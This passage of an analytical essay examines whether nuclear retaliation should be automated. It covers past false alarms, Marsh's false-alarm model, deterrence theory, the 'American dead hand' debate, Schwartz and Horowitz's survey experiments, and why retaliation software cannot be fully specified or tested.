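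The alarm of 15 March 1980 is more troubling for a counting rule. The Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the predicted landing area for one of them was unusual. The launches were real, so a satellite report of them would have been correct. It is unclear whether a radar also tracked the missiles. If one did, and if intelligence agencies noticed the forces preparing for the exercise, a program could have counted three true signs without any attack. Checking the sensors for faults would not have helped, because there were none. The program would have needed information showing that the missiles were not heading for the United States or that they were part of an exercise.

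Ambiguous readings were also common. American officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor data in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, not counting those about possible threats. All of them followed either a real detection by a sensor or a change to the sensors. Computer and communications faults also occurred, perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980. The invented example's figure of 1,000 occasions a year is therefore modest.

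### Marsh's model of the American system

Marsh used the American record to estimate how often false alarms might lead to war. Her 1985 model divides a missile's flight into steps, from launch to the last moment when the president could order a response, with satellite detection, radar confirmation and a series of conferences in between. She ran it for an attack by intercontinental missiles, an attack from submarines and a test launch.

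She then compared two policies. In her terms, launch on warning means acting on one family of sensors, with low confidence. Launch under attack means waiting until two families agree, so that NORAD can report high confidence.

She put the false-alarm rate at one a year, based on the six occasions when senior officers had joined a conference, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. Her table covers seven years, so the average is slightly lower. At her rate, an accidental war could come after an average of one year if the president launched on a single alarm. She calls this a lower bound because an alarm would have to last long enough to convince the president.

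If two families of sensors must agree, a second false alarm has to begin while the first is still unresolved. Marsh allowed 30 minutes for the missile's flight and subtracted three to carry out the launch order, leaving 27 minutes. She assumed that false alarms arrive at random and independently:

P(second false alarm within 27 minutes) ≈ 27 / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.000051

At one false alarm a year, a pair that close together would occur about once in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes and the average wait for such a pair is 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the United States would probably never launch by accident under a policy that required warnings from both families of sensors.

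The one-year figure is probably much too pessimistic even for a policy of launching on one family of sensors. Marsh's version of the policy requires the sensor site to confirm the threat, and she says that in all six cases the site's own display showed no sign of an attack.

The estimate of 19,467 years is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms are independent. Marsh calls it a lower bound too, because her one alarm a year includes pairs from the same family of sensors, which would not confirm each other. But if one false alarm in a hundred came from a fault that affected both families at once, the wait would fall to about a century. Little more than five years before she wrote, the tape had put a complete attack on the displays, although the sensors showed no attack. Her model leaves out sabotage and human error in communications, and she accepts that sabotage and the spread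 of nuclear weapons would shorten the wait.

### Safeguards or luck?

American officials took the record as proof that the safeguards worked. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter after the June alarms that the country had to be ready for another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. Time magazine quoted a stronger statement, that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. Borning, a critic of relying on computers, also thought that the United States had been nowhere near launching.

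In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, officers checked sensors that did not share the fault, and those sensors contradicted the displays. This is good evidence that the safeguard works against false data inside the warning computers, but it does not show whether the safeguard works when several sensors correctly detect a real object, such as a missile on a training flight.

No false alarm has led to nuclear war in the 66 years since the moon alarm, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If such wars came at random, once a century on average, there would still be a 52% chance of having none in that time. The record also comes from a system in which people made the decision, so it is poor evidence about one in which software makes it.

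The Soviet news agency TASS disagreed, saying in a report printed by the New Zealand newspaper Press (1980) that the June malfunction had left the world "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes. TASS had an obvious interest in saying so. Forden makes a better case, pointing out that each repair dealt with the previous failure. The United States built a separate training site after the tape incident, but the chip failed seven months after that incident. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the GAO, the American government's auditor, thought the changes made after June 1980 should prevent false alerts of the same kind, which is a narrower claim than preventing all false alerts.

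To show that luck prevented a war, we have to identify a small change that would have caused one. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched in 1983 if sunlight had produced hundreds of false missile detections instead of a handful. But even hundreds would not have led to a launch if Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions anyway. In June 1980, even if the chip had produced more convincing numbers, the sensors would still have shown no missiles.

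Luck seems to have mattered more in keeping these false alarms from happening at the same time. As far as is known, no training tape ran while a radar was tracking an unexpected rocket, and no chip failed on the night of the four reports in 1956. Two independent faults rarely coincide, but a crisis makes some coincidences more likely because more aircraft fly, more forces exercise and more people are watching.

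### The alarms nobody published

Four of the six alarms reached American commanders, and only those of 1983 and 1995 arose in Moscow's warning system. This split reflects what each country made public more than the quality of its equipment. Borning could not establish in 1987 whether Soviet warning systems had failed in the same way. He cites a Soviet academician's paper on accidental war that discussed the American failures but no Soviet ones. In 1980, an assistant defense secretary would not tell reporters whether Washington knew of similar Soviet alarms.

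The American record has gaps too. The Pentagon said it would not have disclosed its warning failures if hints had not leaked to the press. China, India and Pakistan do not appear among the six, but their systems may have had false alarms that remain undisclosed. The 1983 alarm, by PIR Center's account, first became public in an interview ten years later.

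## Does an automatic threat deter better, and at what price?

Supporters of automatic retaliation accept some risk of a false launch because they think an automatic threat is harder to doubt than one that depends on a person's decision. The argument is reasonable for a country that could lose its leaders and most of its weapons in a first strike. It is much weaker for a country with missile submarines at sea, and in most circumstances it does not justify acting on three signs instead of four.

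### Why an enemy might doubt a human threat

Suppose a nuclear attack has destroyed a country's cities, and its surviving leaders are deciding whether to strike back. They had threatened retaliation to prevent the attack, but the attack has already happened. Striking back would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back, and the enemy might fire again. Leaders who cared only about what they could still change might decide not to retaliate. An enemy that expected this would have little reason to fear the threat.

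In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) discussed how people make threats and commitments that others will believe. One way is to give up the freedom to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, where the other can see it, will probably win, because only the other driver can still prevent the crash.

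Automated launch comes close to removing the choice of whether to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare it with weaker commitments, such as making a public threat, putting missiles on high alert, or letting junior officers launch, all of which still require a person to choose to fire. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". They also point out that even automated launch is an incomplete commitment, because people must design the system and switch it on, and might keep a way to override it.

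Schelling called his other solution the threat that leaves something to chance. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die. But as Schwartz and Horowitz explain, one climber can move closer to the edge. Both might then slip, so the other may give in to end the danger.

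The example of the climbers supports automation less than it first appears to. If a moderate risk is enough to deter, retaliation does not have to be certain. An enemy that expects to gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation should hold back if the chance of retaliation is above 10%. People who have just lost their cities seem at least that likely to strike back, if only out of anger or duty.

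Schelling's climber can also step back once the other climber gives in. A program that is always on could launch by mistake however well the enemy behaves, so this risk gives the enemy no reason to behave well. A program that leaders switch on in a crisis and off afterwards is closer to what Schelling had in mind.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took automatic retaliation to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. If an enemy attacked the United States, the computer would detonate the bombs, and nobody could stop it. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn was making fun of the orthodox view at the time that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable.

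According to a Hudson Institute summary, Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine meets most of these criteria. In a passage on Quotewise's quotations page, *Herman Kahn*, he accepts that it "maximizes the probability that deterrence will work", and even that it minimises accidents and miscalculations. He still calls it "totally unsatisfactory", because a failure would kill too many people and leave nobody a chance to intervene.

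Letting leaders control the machine did not satisfy him either. He doubted that any government would spend billions of dollars to give a few people that much power over the world. He also worried that another nuclear power might set the machine off.

A program that fired an ordinary arsenal would do less damage than Kahn's machine, but his objection still applies. A low chance of failure is not enough to justify a deterrent whose failure would be catastrophic. Designers who considered only deterrence would keep making retaliation more certain and end up with something like the machine he rejected.

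### Before the attack and after it

The rule that deters best before an attack may be a bad rule to follow once the signs appear. In the simplest model of deterrence, the enemy attacks only if

gain from attacking > probability of retaliation × harm from retaliation

In the invented example, where each sign appears in 90% of attacks, a four-of-five rule triggers retaliation in 92% of attacks and a three-of-five rule in 99%. The looser rule would change an enemy's decision only if its gain from attacking was between 92% and 99% of the harm it would suffer from retaliation, and it is hard to think of a real enemy in that position.

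The looser rule looks much better if the enemy can hide signs, for example by concealing its preparations or disabling a radar. The table shows how often each rule would retaliate if the hidden signs never appeared and the others still appeared 90% of the time.

| Rule | No signs hidden | One sign hidden | Two signs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Four of five | 92% | 66% | 0% |
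| Three of five | 99% | 95% | 73% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 99.6% | 97% |

An enemy that could hide two of the five signs would have nothing to fear from a program that requires four, but one that requires three would probably still retaliate. This is the best argument for acting on three signs, though it assumes that the program is the only means of retaliation. If submarines would retaliate for 90% of attacks independently of the program, adding a three-of-five program would raise the chance of retaliation only to about 97%.

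Once three signs have appeared, the threat has already failed to prevent the attack if it is real. If the alarm is false, a launch would start a nuclear war for no benefit. The rule may have deterred attacks in earlier years, but firing now adds nothing to that. A leader who was free to choose might therefore ignore the rule, while a machine would follow it. The enemy believes the threat because the machine cannot depart from the rule, which also means that nobody can correct its mistake.

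Successful deterrence also makes the signs less trustworthy. If the threat worked perfectly, there would be no attacks, and every launch the program made would be a mistake. If the threat deterred nine out of ten attacks, four signs in calm times would mean a 40% probability of attack instead of 87%. A program that treated a mistaken launch and a missed attack as equally bad should then wait for all five signs. But if the designers tightened the rule and the enemy found out, the threat might deter fewer attacks.

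### How many signs, if deaths are what counts?

To use the cost formula, someone must judge how bad a false launch is compared with a missed attack, and that judgment depends on what the designers count as a loss. The table uses the invented example in calm times.

| What the designers count | False launch compared with a missed attack | Signs required |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on both sides, if retaliation would save nobody | A missed attack adds no deaths | No number is enough |
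| Deaths at home, if retaliation would save one life for every 100 that a false launch would cost | 100 times as bad | Five |
| Failing to answer an attack, as much as starting a war by mistake | Equally bad | Four |
| Failing to answer an attack, far above everything else | Less than 1/130 as bad | Three |

Retaliation could save lives at home if it destroyed weapons the enemy had not yet fired. Otherwise, designers who count only deaths have no reason to launch once an attack is under way. To justify any of the other thresholds, they must value something else, such as punishing the attacker or keeping the country's word.

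These rows leave out deterrence because it works before the signs appear. To include it, the designers could compare the rules over many years and count every nuclear war as an equal loss, whoever starts it. In the invented example, a four-of-five rule causes about one more false launch in 20,000 years than a five-of-five rule. If the enemy would attack once in a thousand years under the five-of-five rule, the four-of-five rule is worthwhile if it deters more than one in twenty of those attacks.

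Lowering the threshold from four signs to three is much harder to justify. In calm times, the three-of-five rule produces about ten false launches for every real attack, so it would cause far more wars than it prevented even if it deterred every attack.

A crisis could reverse this result. If a real attack were a thousand times as likely, as in the invented crisis, the three-of-five rule would need to deter only about one attack in a hundred to be worthwhile. This optimistically assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis and that no single fault sets off several signs.

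The calculation also leaves out the enemy's fear of the program. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational opponents could make an attack more likely because each feared what the other feared. Under a three-of-five rule, the enemy would face about a 1% chance each year of a nuclear strike by mistake. In a crisis, it might strike first or loosen its own rule, and either response would make war more likely.

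### The American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an American system in two articles for War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand* in August 2019 and *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* about five years later. They worry more about an American president not having time to retaliate than about one refusing to.

Lowther and McGiffin cite a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Other new cruise missiles are hard to detect on radar, and one Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container. An enemy could use such weapons to disable the American command system before the main attack. An enemy that believed this would work might no longer fear retaliation.

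Lowther and McGiffin discuss three alternatives to automation and see drawbacks in all of them. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would still have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could attack first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little time to respond as Americans do and might agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin also admit that artificial intelligence is "no panacea" and do not insist that the country choose it.

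The sequel adds a manual mode and an automatic mode. In manual mode, the system would show the president the response that best matched decisions he had made before the crisis. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the enemy, like the driver in Schelling's game of chicken who throws out his steering wheel where the other driver can see it.

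The sequel also proposes a safeguard in which several algorithms of different designs would assess the same data, and a person would have to step in if they disagreed. With partial evidence, this would give up much of the automation, because different algorithms might well disagree when only three of the five signs are present. The decision would then go back to a person just when the evidence was hardest to interpret. If the attack had already killed the people in command, the system might not respond at all.

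#### The submarine reply

Critics answered that the United States can already retaliate after losing its land-based missiles and its capital. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, points out that some American missile submarines are always at sea, and suggests that they could carry letters of last resort, as British ones do. He also proposes that the next presidential aircraft be able to refuel in flight, which could give a president extra hours to decide.

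O'Brien also disputes the claim about time. He writes that Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over intercontinental distances, so it gives more warning. Its unpredictable path makes the target harder to identify, but a president can still see that an attack is coming. He accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington would be dangerous, but says this threat has existed for decades. The two sides are partly discussing different weapons, since the six-minute estimate concerns cruise missiles, not glide vehicles.

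The political scientist Michael Horowitz made a similar argument in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), saying that a country that can always retaliate later can cope with having less time to decide. Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. This is true, but their own system has the same problem, because it would respond to missiles already in flight. Firing sooner might save some American missiles in their silos, but it would not save the cities the incoming warheads were about to hit. Like the submarines, the system protects cities only by deterring an attack.

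Schelling similarly wrote, in an article on accidental war for Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the United States had to be able to respond with care and control, and that perhaps most important was "a force that can survive". Even people who want more artificial intelligence in nuclear command often do not support automatic launch. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker favoured using AI in almost the entire system, but not giving it authority to release weapons without human oversight.

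The submarine argument depends on submarines staying hidden. Gottemoeller (2021) warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and better data analysis may make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, so that states could no longer be sure of answering a first strike. That would strengthen the case for automation. But an attacker would still have to destroy nearly every submarine at about the same time, which is much harder than detecting one.

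The argument is also weaker for countries that rely on vulnerable land-based missiles. The discussion outline in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the view that the United States doesn't need an automated chain of command but Russia does.

#### A secret rule and a published one

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film partly inspired by Kahn's machine, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device but does not tell the Americans in time. Field quotes the title character's complaint that the whole point of the machine is lost "if you keep it a secret". Perimeter had the same weakness as a deterrent, because it was on duty for eight years before Blair publicly described it in 1993.

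A secret system could still be useful by reassuring the leaders who control it. In the sequel, Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Perimeter gave Soviet leaders confidence that retaliation would follow even if they died, so they could ride out a first strike. This might have made them less likely to launch on a false alarm, even if no American had heard of the system.

Publishing the rule would create a different weakness. If the program required four of the five signs, an enemy would know it had to hide two, and a third country or terrorist group that wanted to start a war would know how many to fake. Schwartz and Horowitz write in War on the Rocks that states are very unlikely to share the code of such a system, for fear that an enemy would find a flaw in it.

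Some evidence from war games suggests that opponents would exploit a weakness in a nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite games in which many players who could break into their opponent's system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that advantage went on to launch a nuclear attack. The players included military officers and government officials.

A state could compromise by announcing the program but keeping the threshold secret, so that the enemy would not know how many signs it had to hide. The enemy would also have trouble checking whether the program existed, which might tempt the state to bluff. If a bluff deters as well as a real program, the real one adds only the risk of a false launch. However, the enemy might discover the bluff through spies or intercepted messages, and would then be less likely to believe the state's next threat.

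Keeping the rule secret would not protect the sensors. O'Brien expects an enemy to feed them misleading data before a crisis and destroy many of them during one. He questions whether a system cautious enough to ignore such disturbances could still solve the problem it was built for. A stricter threshold makes it harder to trick the system into launching, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation by deceiving the sensors.

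### A test on British politicians and voters

The most direct evidence on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive comes from three survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO attacks Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft.

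Some respondents read that Putin would control the launch. Others read that a Russian artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted, and said whether they would still support British participation in the strikes.

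| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Threats shown to each person | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both threats |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | 9 points lower with automation |
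| Expected chance of a nuclear accident | 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first public sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat under Putin's control. Between 42% and 47% still supported defying the threat, whichever version they had read. The second public experiment removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

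The results for the MPs are harder to explain. In theory, automation makes people back down by making a threat more believable. The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat, but did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Another possibility is that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

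Both explanations are plausible, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed them to explain a result they had not predicted. Each MP also saw both threats, which may have encouraged the MPs to look for a difference. The researchers chose this design because so few MPs took part, and they cite research supporting it.

Plain language may also account for some of the credibility people attribute to automation. An earlier version of the paper included a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats, one with a machine and one without, were more believable than the vague one, so a state could make its threats more credible just by stating them clearly.

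The experiments cannot show what leaders would do in a real crisis. The respondents risked nothing and had no advisers or allies to consult. The scenario also told them that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to work out whether Russia was bluffing. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz describe effects of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest".

#### From coercion to retaliation

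In the scenario, an aggressor tries to keep what it has taken. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) distinguish this scenario from Perimeter, which they call fundamentally defensive.

Automation would probably add less credibility to a threat to retaliate than to a threat to start a nuclear war. Starting one over Estonia would be close to suicidal for Russia, so people have good reason to doubt a human threat to do it, and automation could make that threat much more believable. Most people already expect a country to answer a nuclear attack on its own cities, so automation cannot add much credibility there, at least if the enemy doubts only the victim's willingness to retaliate.

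The experiments provide little guidance when the doubt is about whether the victim could retaliate. Both versions of the scenario assumed that Russia could fire and differed only in who would decide. Perimeter, like the system Lowther and McGiffin propose, is meant for an attack that kills the leaders or leaves them no time to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz note that automation could, in theory, help a country without secure forces deter such an attack, but they did not test this.

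The public's fear of accidents seems more likely to carry over to a defensive system, where a faulty sensor is just as dangerous. An enemy with that fear might become more cautious, or might strike before the program made a mistake. But the MPs did not think automation made accidents more likely, so it is unclear whether real decision-makers would react in either of these ways.

The experiments also did not vary how much evidence would trigger a launch. In both versions, Putin promised to launch at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Even if automation makes a threat more persuasive, there is no experimental evidence that a program acting on three signs would deter an enemy better than one that waited for four.

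## Why must the decision be fixed years before it is used?

The decision must be fixed early because a program can apply only a rule that somebody has already written, and military software takes years to write, check and install. The software may then stay in use for decades, so whoever chooses between three signs and four is deciding how to answer an attack that may come from weapons nobody has built yet. Supporters of automatic retaliation also want the decision fixed in advance to make the threat believable.

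### From a policy to a line of code

No public record shows how any state chose the number of signs to require. But Borning describes the stages that American military software went through in the 1980s, and a retaliation program would probably have gone through the same ones. A Defense Department standard, DOD-STD-2167, governed how contractors specified, designed, wrote and tested such software. The department also required seven formal reviews, and typically hired a second company to help with some of them. The table applies these stages to the five-sign illustration.

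| Stage | What happens to the number | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A policy of answering "a confirmed attack" becomes "at least three signs" | Officials, military planners, the contractor's analysts |
| Design | Engineers choose each sensor's cut-off and how long a sign stays valid | The contractor's engineers |
| Coding | A programmer types in the number | One programmer |
| Testing | Testers check that the program launches on three signs and holds on two | Testers, perhaps from a second company |
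| Certification | Reviewers check that the specification, the program and the test results agree | Defense Department reviewers |
| Service | Programmers correct faults and connect new sensors | Maintenance staff, often junior |

Most of these people never have to ask whether three is the right number of signs. Typical contracts have required a test for every item in the specification. If the specified threshold is three, the testers feed in three signs and check that the program launches. A working program would pass the equivalent test for four just as easily.

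The important choice comes in the first row, where somebody turns a policy into a number. In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) imagines how an intention changes as it passes down such a chain. The people want peace, and the president takes this to mean a strong defence. The Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, whose designers ask for a system to monitor radar signals. At the end of the chain, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a particular wire. Smith asks whose intention the program must satisfy to count as correct.

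Engineers can also change the effect of the chosen number without changing the number itself. Suppose officials choose four signs, and the engineers later make every sensor more sensitive, so that each gives a false sign on 3% of occasions instead of 1%. In the invented example, a four-of-five rule would then launch by mistake about once in 250 years instead of once in 20,000. The specification would still require four signs, and the officials who chose that number might never hear about the new sensor cut-offs.

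The president in office when the software launches a strike might not know how many signs of attack it requires. Officials could have set that threshold several presidencies earlier, and the president might have learned from a short briefing only that the system responds to a confirmed attack. Keeping the threshold secret from enemies would also mean keeping it from voters and most legislators.

#### Twenty years behind

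Such equipment can stay in service long after it is designed, as NORAD's computers did. In August 1984, NORAD's five largest on-line machines were Honeywell 6080s, from a series Honeywell had designed in the mid-1960s. The series was meant mainly for batch processing, in which a computer works through a queue of jobs, and not for following events as they happen. A 1982 congressional report called NORAD's computers "dangerously obsolete". In 1987, Borning reported plans to replace them in 1988, more than twenty years after the original design.

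Money and military careers contributed to this. Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'* in the magazine *Science for the People*, notes that Hart and Goldwater found long delays in buying data-processing equipment for missile warning. The Pentagon had begun to standardise its worldwide command computers in 1970, and after ten years and a billion dollars they still had many faults. An admiral said he would "really wonder about an officer who wanted to make a career in computers".

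The software may have been newer than the machines it ran on. But a rule written when Honeywell designed the series could not have included a sign from the American infrared satellites, which came later. More accurate missiles had also changed how much a country could lose by waiting. A threshold that made sense in 1965 would therefore have needed review by 1985.

Revising the program could also introduce new errors. Borning cites an estimate that between 20% and 50% of software fixes do so. Even at the lower figure, ten independent fixes would have an 89% chance of adding at least one error. Repeating the old tests after each change would catch some of these errors but could miss those that appear only occasionally. A fault that programmers had introduced while correcting an earlier one delayed the first launch of the space shuttle, and it had only a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time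 the computers started. The people responsible for a retaliation program would therefore have good reason to leave it alone, even though it would become less suited to current conditions over time.

### Meeting the specification and still being wrong

Thompson accepts, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build reliable hardware and software that does exactly what its specification requires. The system could still do the wrong thing, because the specification lists situations and the action to take in each, and the people who write it cannot list every situation.

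Thompson gives the example of a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the units used, then sends a bill for the rest. If the customer has used nothing more, the program sends a bill for £0.00. The arithmetic is right, but nobody thought about that case. According to Thompson, the 1965 New York blackout had a similar cause. The computers controlling the power grid worked as specified, but the specification did not cover the combination of generator problems that began the failure.

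A proof would not remove the difficulty. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, which they call a proof of correctness. Smith objects to the name because the proof shows only that two descriptions agree. He imagines a program to find two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. Given 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification because it did not rule out 1. If the programmer rules out 1, the next version might return −1 and −14.

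Smith traces the problem to the model on which both the program and the specification depend. A model must leave things out to be simple enough to use. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to its model, but Smith says there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. The warning system's model in 1960 included missiles but not the moon, so proving the program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

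Borning reaches the same conclusion and calls specification the hardest problem in building such software. He allows that mathematicians might prove a specification complete in the narrow sense that it gives an action for every possible input. A five-sign rule easily meets this standard because it has only 32 combinations to cover. But different situations, such as an attack and a large missile exercise, can produce the same combination, and the program would respond to both in the same way.

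Having the program hold fire in any situation its designers did not list would not reliably solve this, because the program can recognise a situation only from its readings, and an unforeseen event may produce readings that are already on the list. In 1975, according to Schaefer, a large gas pipeline fire dazzled an American warning satellite over Siberia, and the US military readily assumed that the Soviet Union had used a secret anti-satellite weapon. A program with an entry for "satellite under attack" and none for pipeline fires would have made the same mistake, and nothing would have triggered a further check.

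People can use facts that nobody put on the list. Smith writes that the officers doubted the 1960 alarm partly because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. None of the five signs records where the enemy's leader is. The designers could add a sixth sign for it, but they would have to think of it first, and the next useful fact would probably be something else.

The argument is still influential. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a later magazine column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

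Thompson goes further and concludes that reliable automatic launch on warning is impossible, "not now, not in five years, not ever". The argument shows that nobody can guarantee a complete specification, but not how often an incomplete one would fail, or that officers would make fewer mistakes. Billing programs have incomplete specifications too, and companies can still use them because customers complain about errors and programmers correct them. Thompson's case against automatic launch therefore also depends on the claim that nobody could correct a retaliation program this way.

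### Why nobody can test it properly

Engineers usually come to trust a complicated system by using it, finding faults and repairing them. But a retaliation program would do its real job at most once. Thompson points out that if it launched by mistake, there might be nobody left to correct the error.

The surrounding command system is also hard to test. By 1987 the United States had never called a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of its warning procedure, which brings in the president. As far as Borning knew, the American and Soviet systems had never been on high alert at the same time, and creating a crisis to test them would be far too dangerous. Even simple parts can fail when nobody uses them. A journalist once asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon. He picked it up and nothing happened. He later explained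 that he had not known to dial 0 for the operator.

Simulation is the obvious substitute, and it can find many faults, such as a program that miscounts when 500 missiles appear at once. But its builders have to decide what an attack looks like, and they will normally use the same assumptions as the specification. If the designers forgot the moon, the simulation would omit it too, and the program would pass. In Smith's terms, a simulation tests the program against the model but does not test the model.

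A separate team could write the simulation and might think of things the designers missed. But both teams would probably rely on the same intelligence about the enemy's weapons and plans, and neither would have seen a nuclear attack.

The state could also connect the finished program to the real sensors but not the missiles, and record each time it would have launched. This test would probably have revealed the problem with the moon quickly. But it would provide little evidence about how the program would behave in crises, which are rare, and none about whether it would recognise an attack. Ten years without a false alarm might still persuade officials to connect the missiles.

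Calculations can also repeat the designers' assumptions. Garwin, the physicist who proposed launching about 50 missiles on a satellite warning, estimated the risk that random electrical noise would imitate the coded launch order. He found that even with 1,000 stray signals a minute, the danger would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the arithmetic but calls it "most misleading" because it leaves out everything else that might go wrong. For example, a valid code sent in response to a false warning would also launch the missiles.

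### Are human orders any different?

Governments also make decisions in advance for people to carry out. War plans list targets years before a war, and a British prime minister's letter of last resort may sit in a submarine's safe until the next prime minister replaces it. Schaefer says the Air Force crews who turn the launch keys act with "automatic efficiency". If these orders are acceptable, it may seem unfair to object to a program because somebody wrote its rule in advance.

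It is fairly accurate to compare launch crews to a program. They receive a coded order, check it and turn their keys, knowing almost nothing about the evidence behind it. Replacing them with a program might change little, apart from removing the small chance that they would refuse.

A war plan usually settles in advance what to do if an attack comes, but leaves someone to judge whether one has come. A program that counts signs of attack settles both in advance. Schaefer quotes a 1979 RAND report which objected that launch under attack would "give the Soviets control over when our ICBM force was used". Under an automatic rule, anything that produced the required readings, including a fault, would trigger a launch.

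People also have to interpret their orders. Smith gives the example of a soldier told to obey his commander, help his fellow soldiers and honour his country. He cannot follow these instructions blindly, because they do not specify what to do in each case, and a court martial may punish him if he obeys an order to murder civilians. Armies expect instructions to be incomplete and rely on the soldier's judgement to fill the gaps. A program has no such judgement unless its designers specify it.

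This advantage disappears if people have no time or freedom to use it. Smith says that a person who had to decide within seconds should worry us as much as a machine, since both would be reasoning from a simplified picture. In 1969, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, similarly complained that launch on warning would leave the decision to a "preprogrammed President". Podvig argued that in June 1980 officers kept following a checklist after NORAD had told them that its sensors showed nothing.

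Written orders can make people behave like programs, but that is a better reason to give officers more time and discretion than to replace them. Orders to people are also easier to change. The Strategic Air Command had new instructions for its duty officers within about four months of the June alarms, while NORAD waited years for new computers.

### A president's decisions, stored in advance

Lowther and McGiffin, who want an American dead hand, partly answer the question of who sets the rule. In their later article for War on the Rocks, they propose something like the Rational Behavior Model, which the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous naval vessels. In this model, artificial intelligence helps to interpret the sensors, but people make the top-level decisions beforehand by working through a set of scenarios and choosing an action for each.

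Soon after the election, a new president would choose, with advisers, a nuclear response to each attack scenario. In a real attack, the system would find the scenario that best matched events and, in automatic mode, authorise the stored response.

This has advantages over a number set in a contractor's specification. The president would know about the decision and have days to think about it, compared with less than ten minutes during an attack. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so the conference might be the first time one had thought seriously about the choice. Each new president would also make the choices again, so they would be a few years old at most.

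The difficulty arises when an attack falls between two scenarios. The article says the system would match the strike to the president's "closest" choice, but does not define closeness. Suppose a president has decided to wait if one missile is coming and to retaliate fully if 300 are coming, and the sensors then detect 40. If closeness is measured by subtraction, the system would wait, because 40 is much closer to 1 than to 300. If it is measured by ratio, the system would retaliate, because 40 is forty times 1, while 300 is only seven and a half times 40. An engineer who chose the measure would therefore have decided for the president whether to retaliate.

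Partial evidence raises the same problem, because the president can set a threshold without anybody mentioning one. Suppose the advisers present two scenarios, one with all five signs and one with two, and the president chooses to retaliate in the first and hold in the second. A system that follows the president's choice in the scenario with the closest number of signs will retaliate on four signs and hold on three. If the advisers had presented scenarios with four signs and one sign, and the president had made the same choices, the system would retaliate on three.

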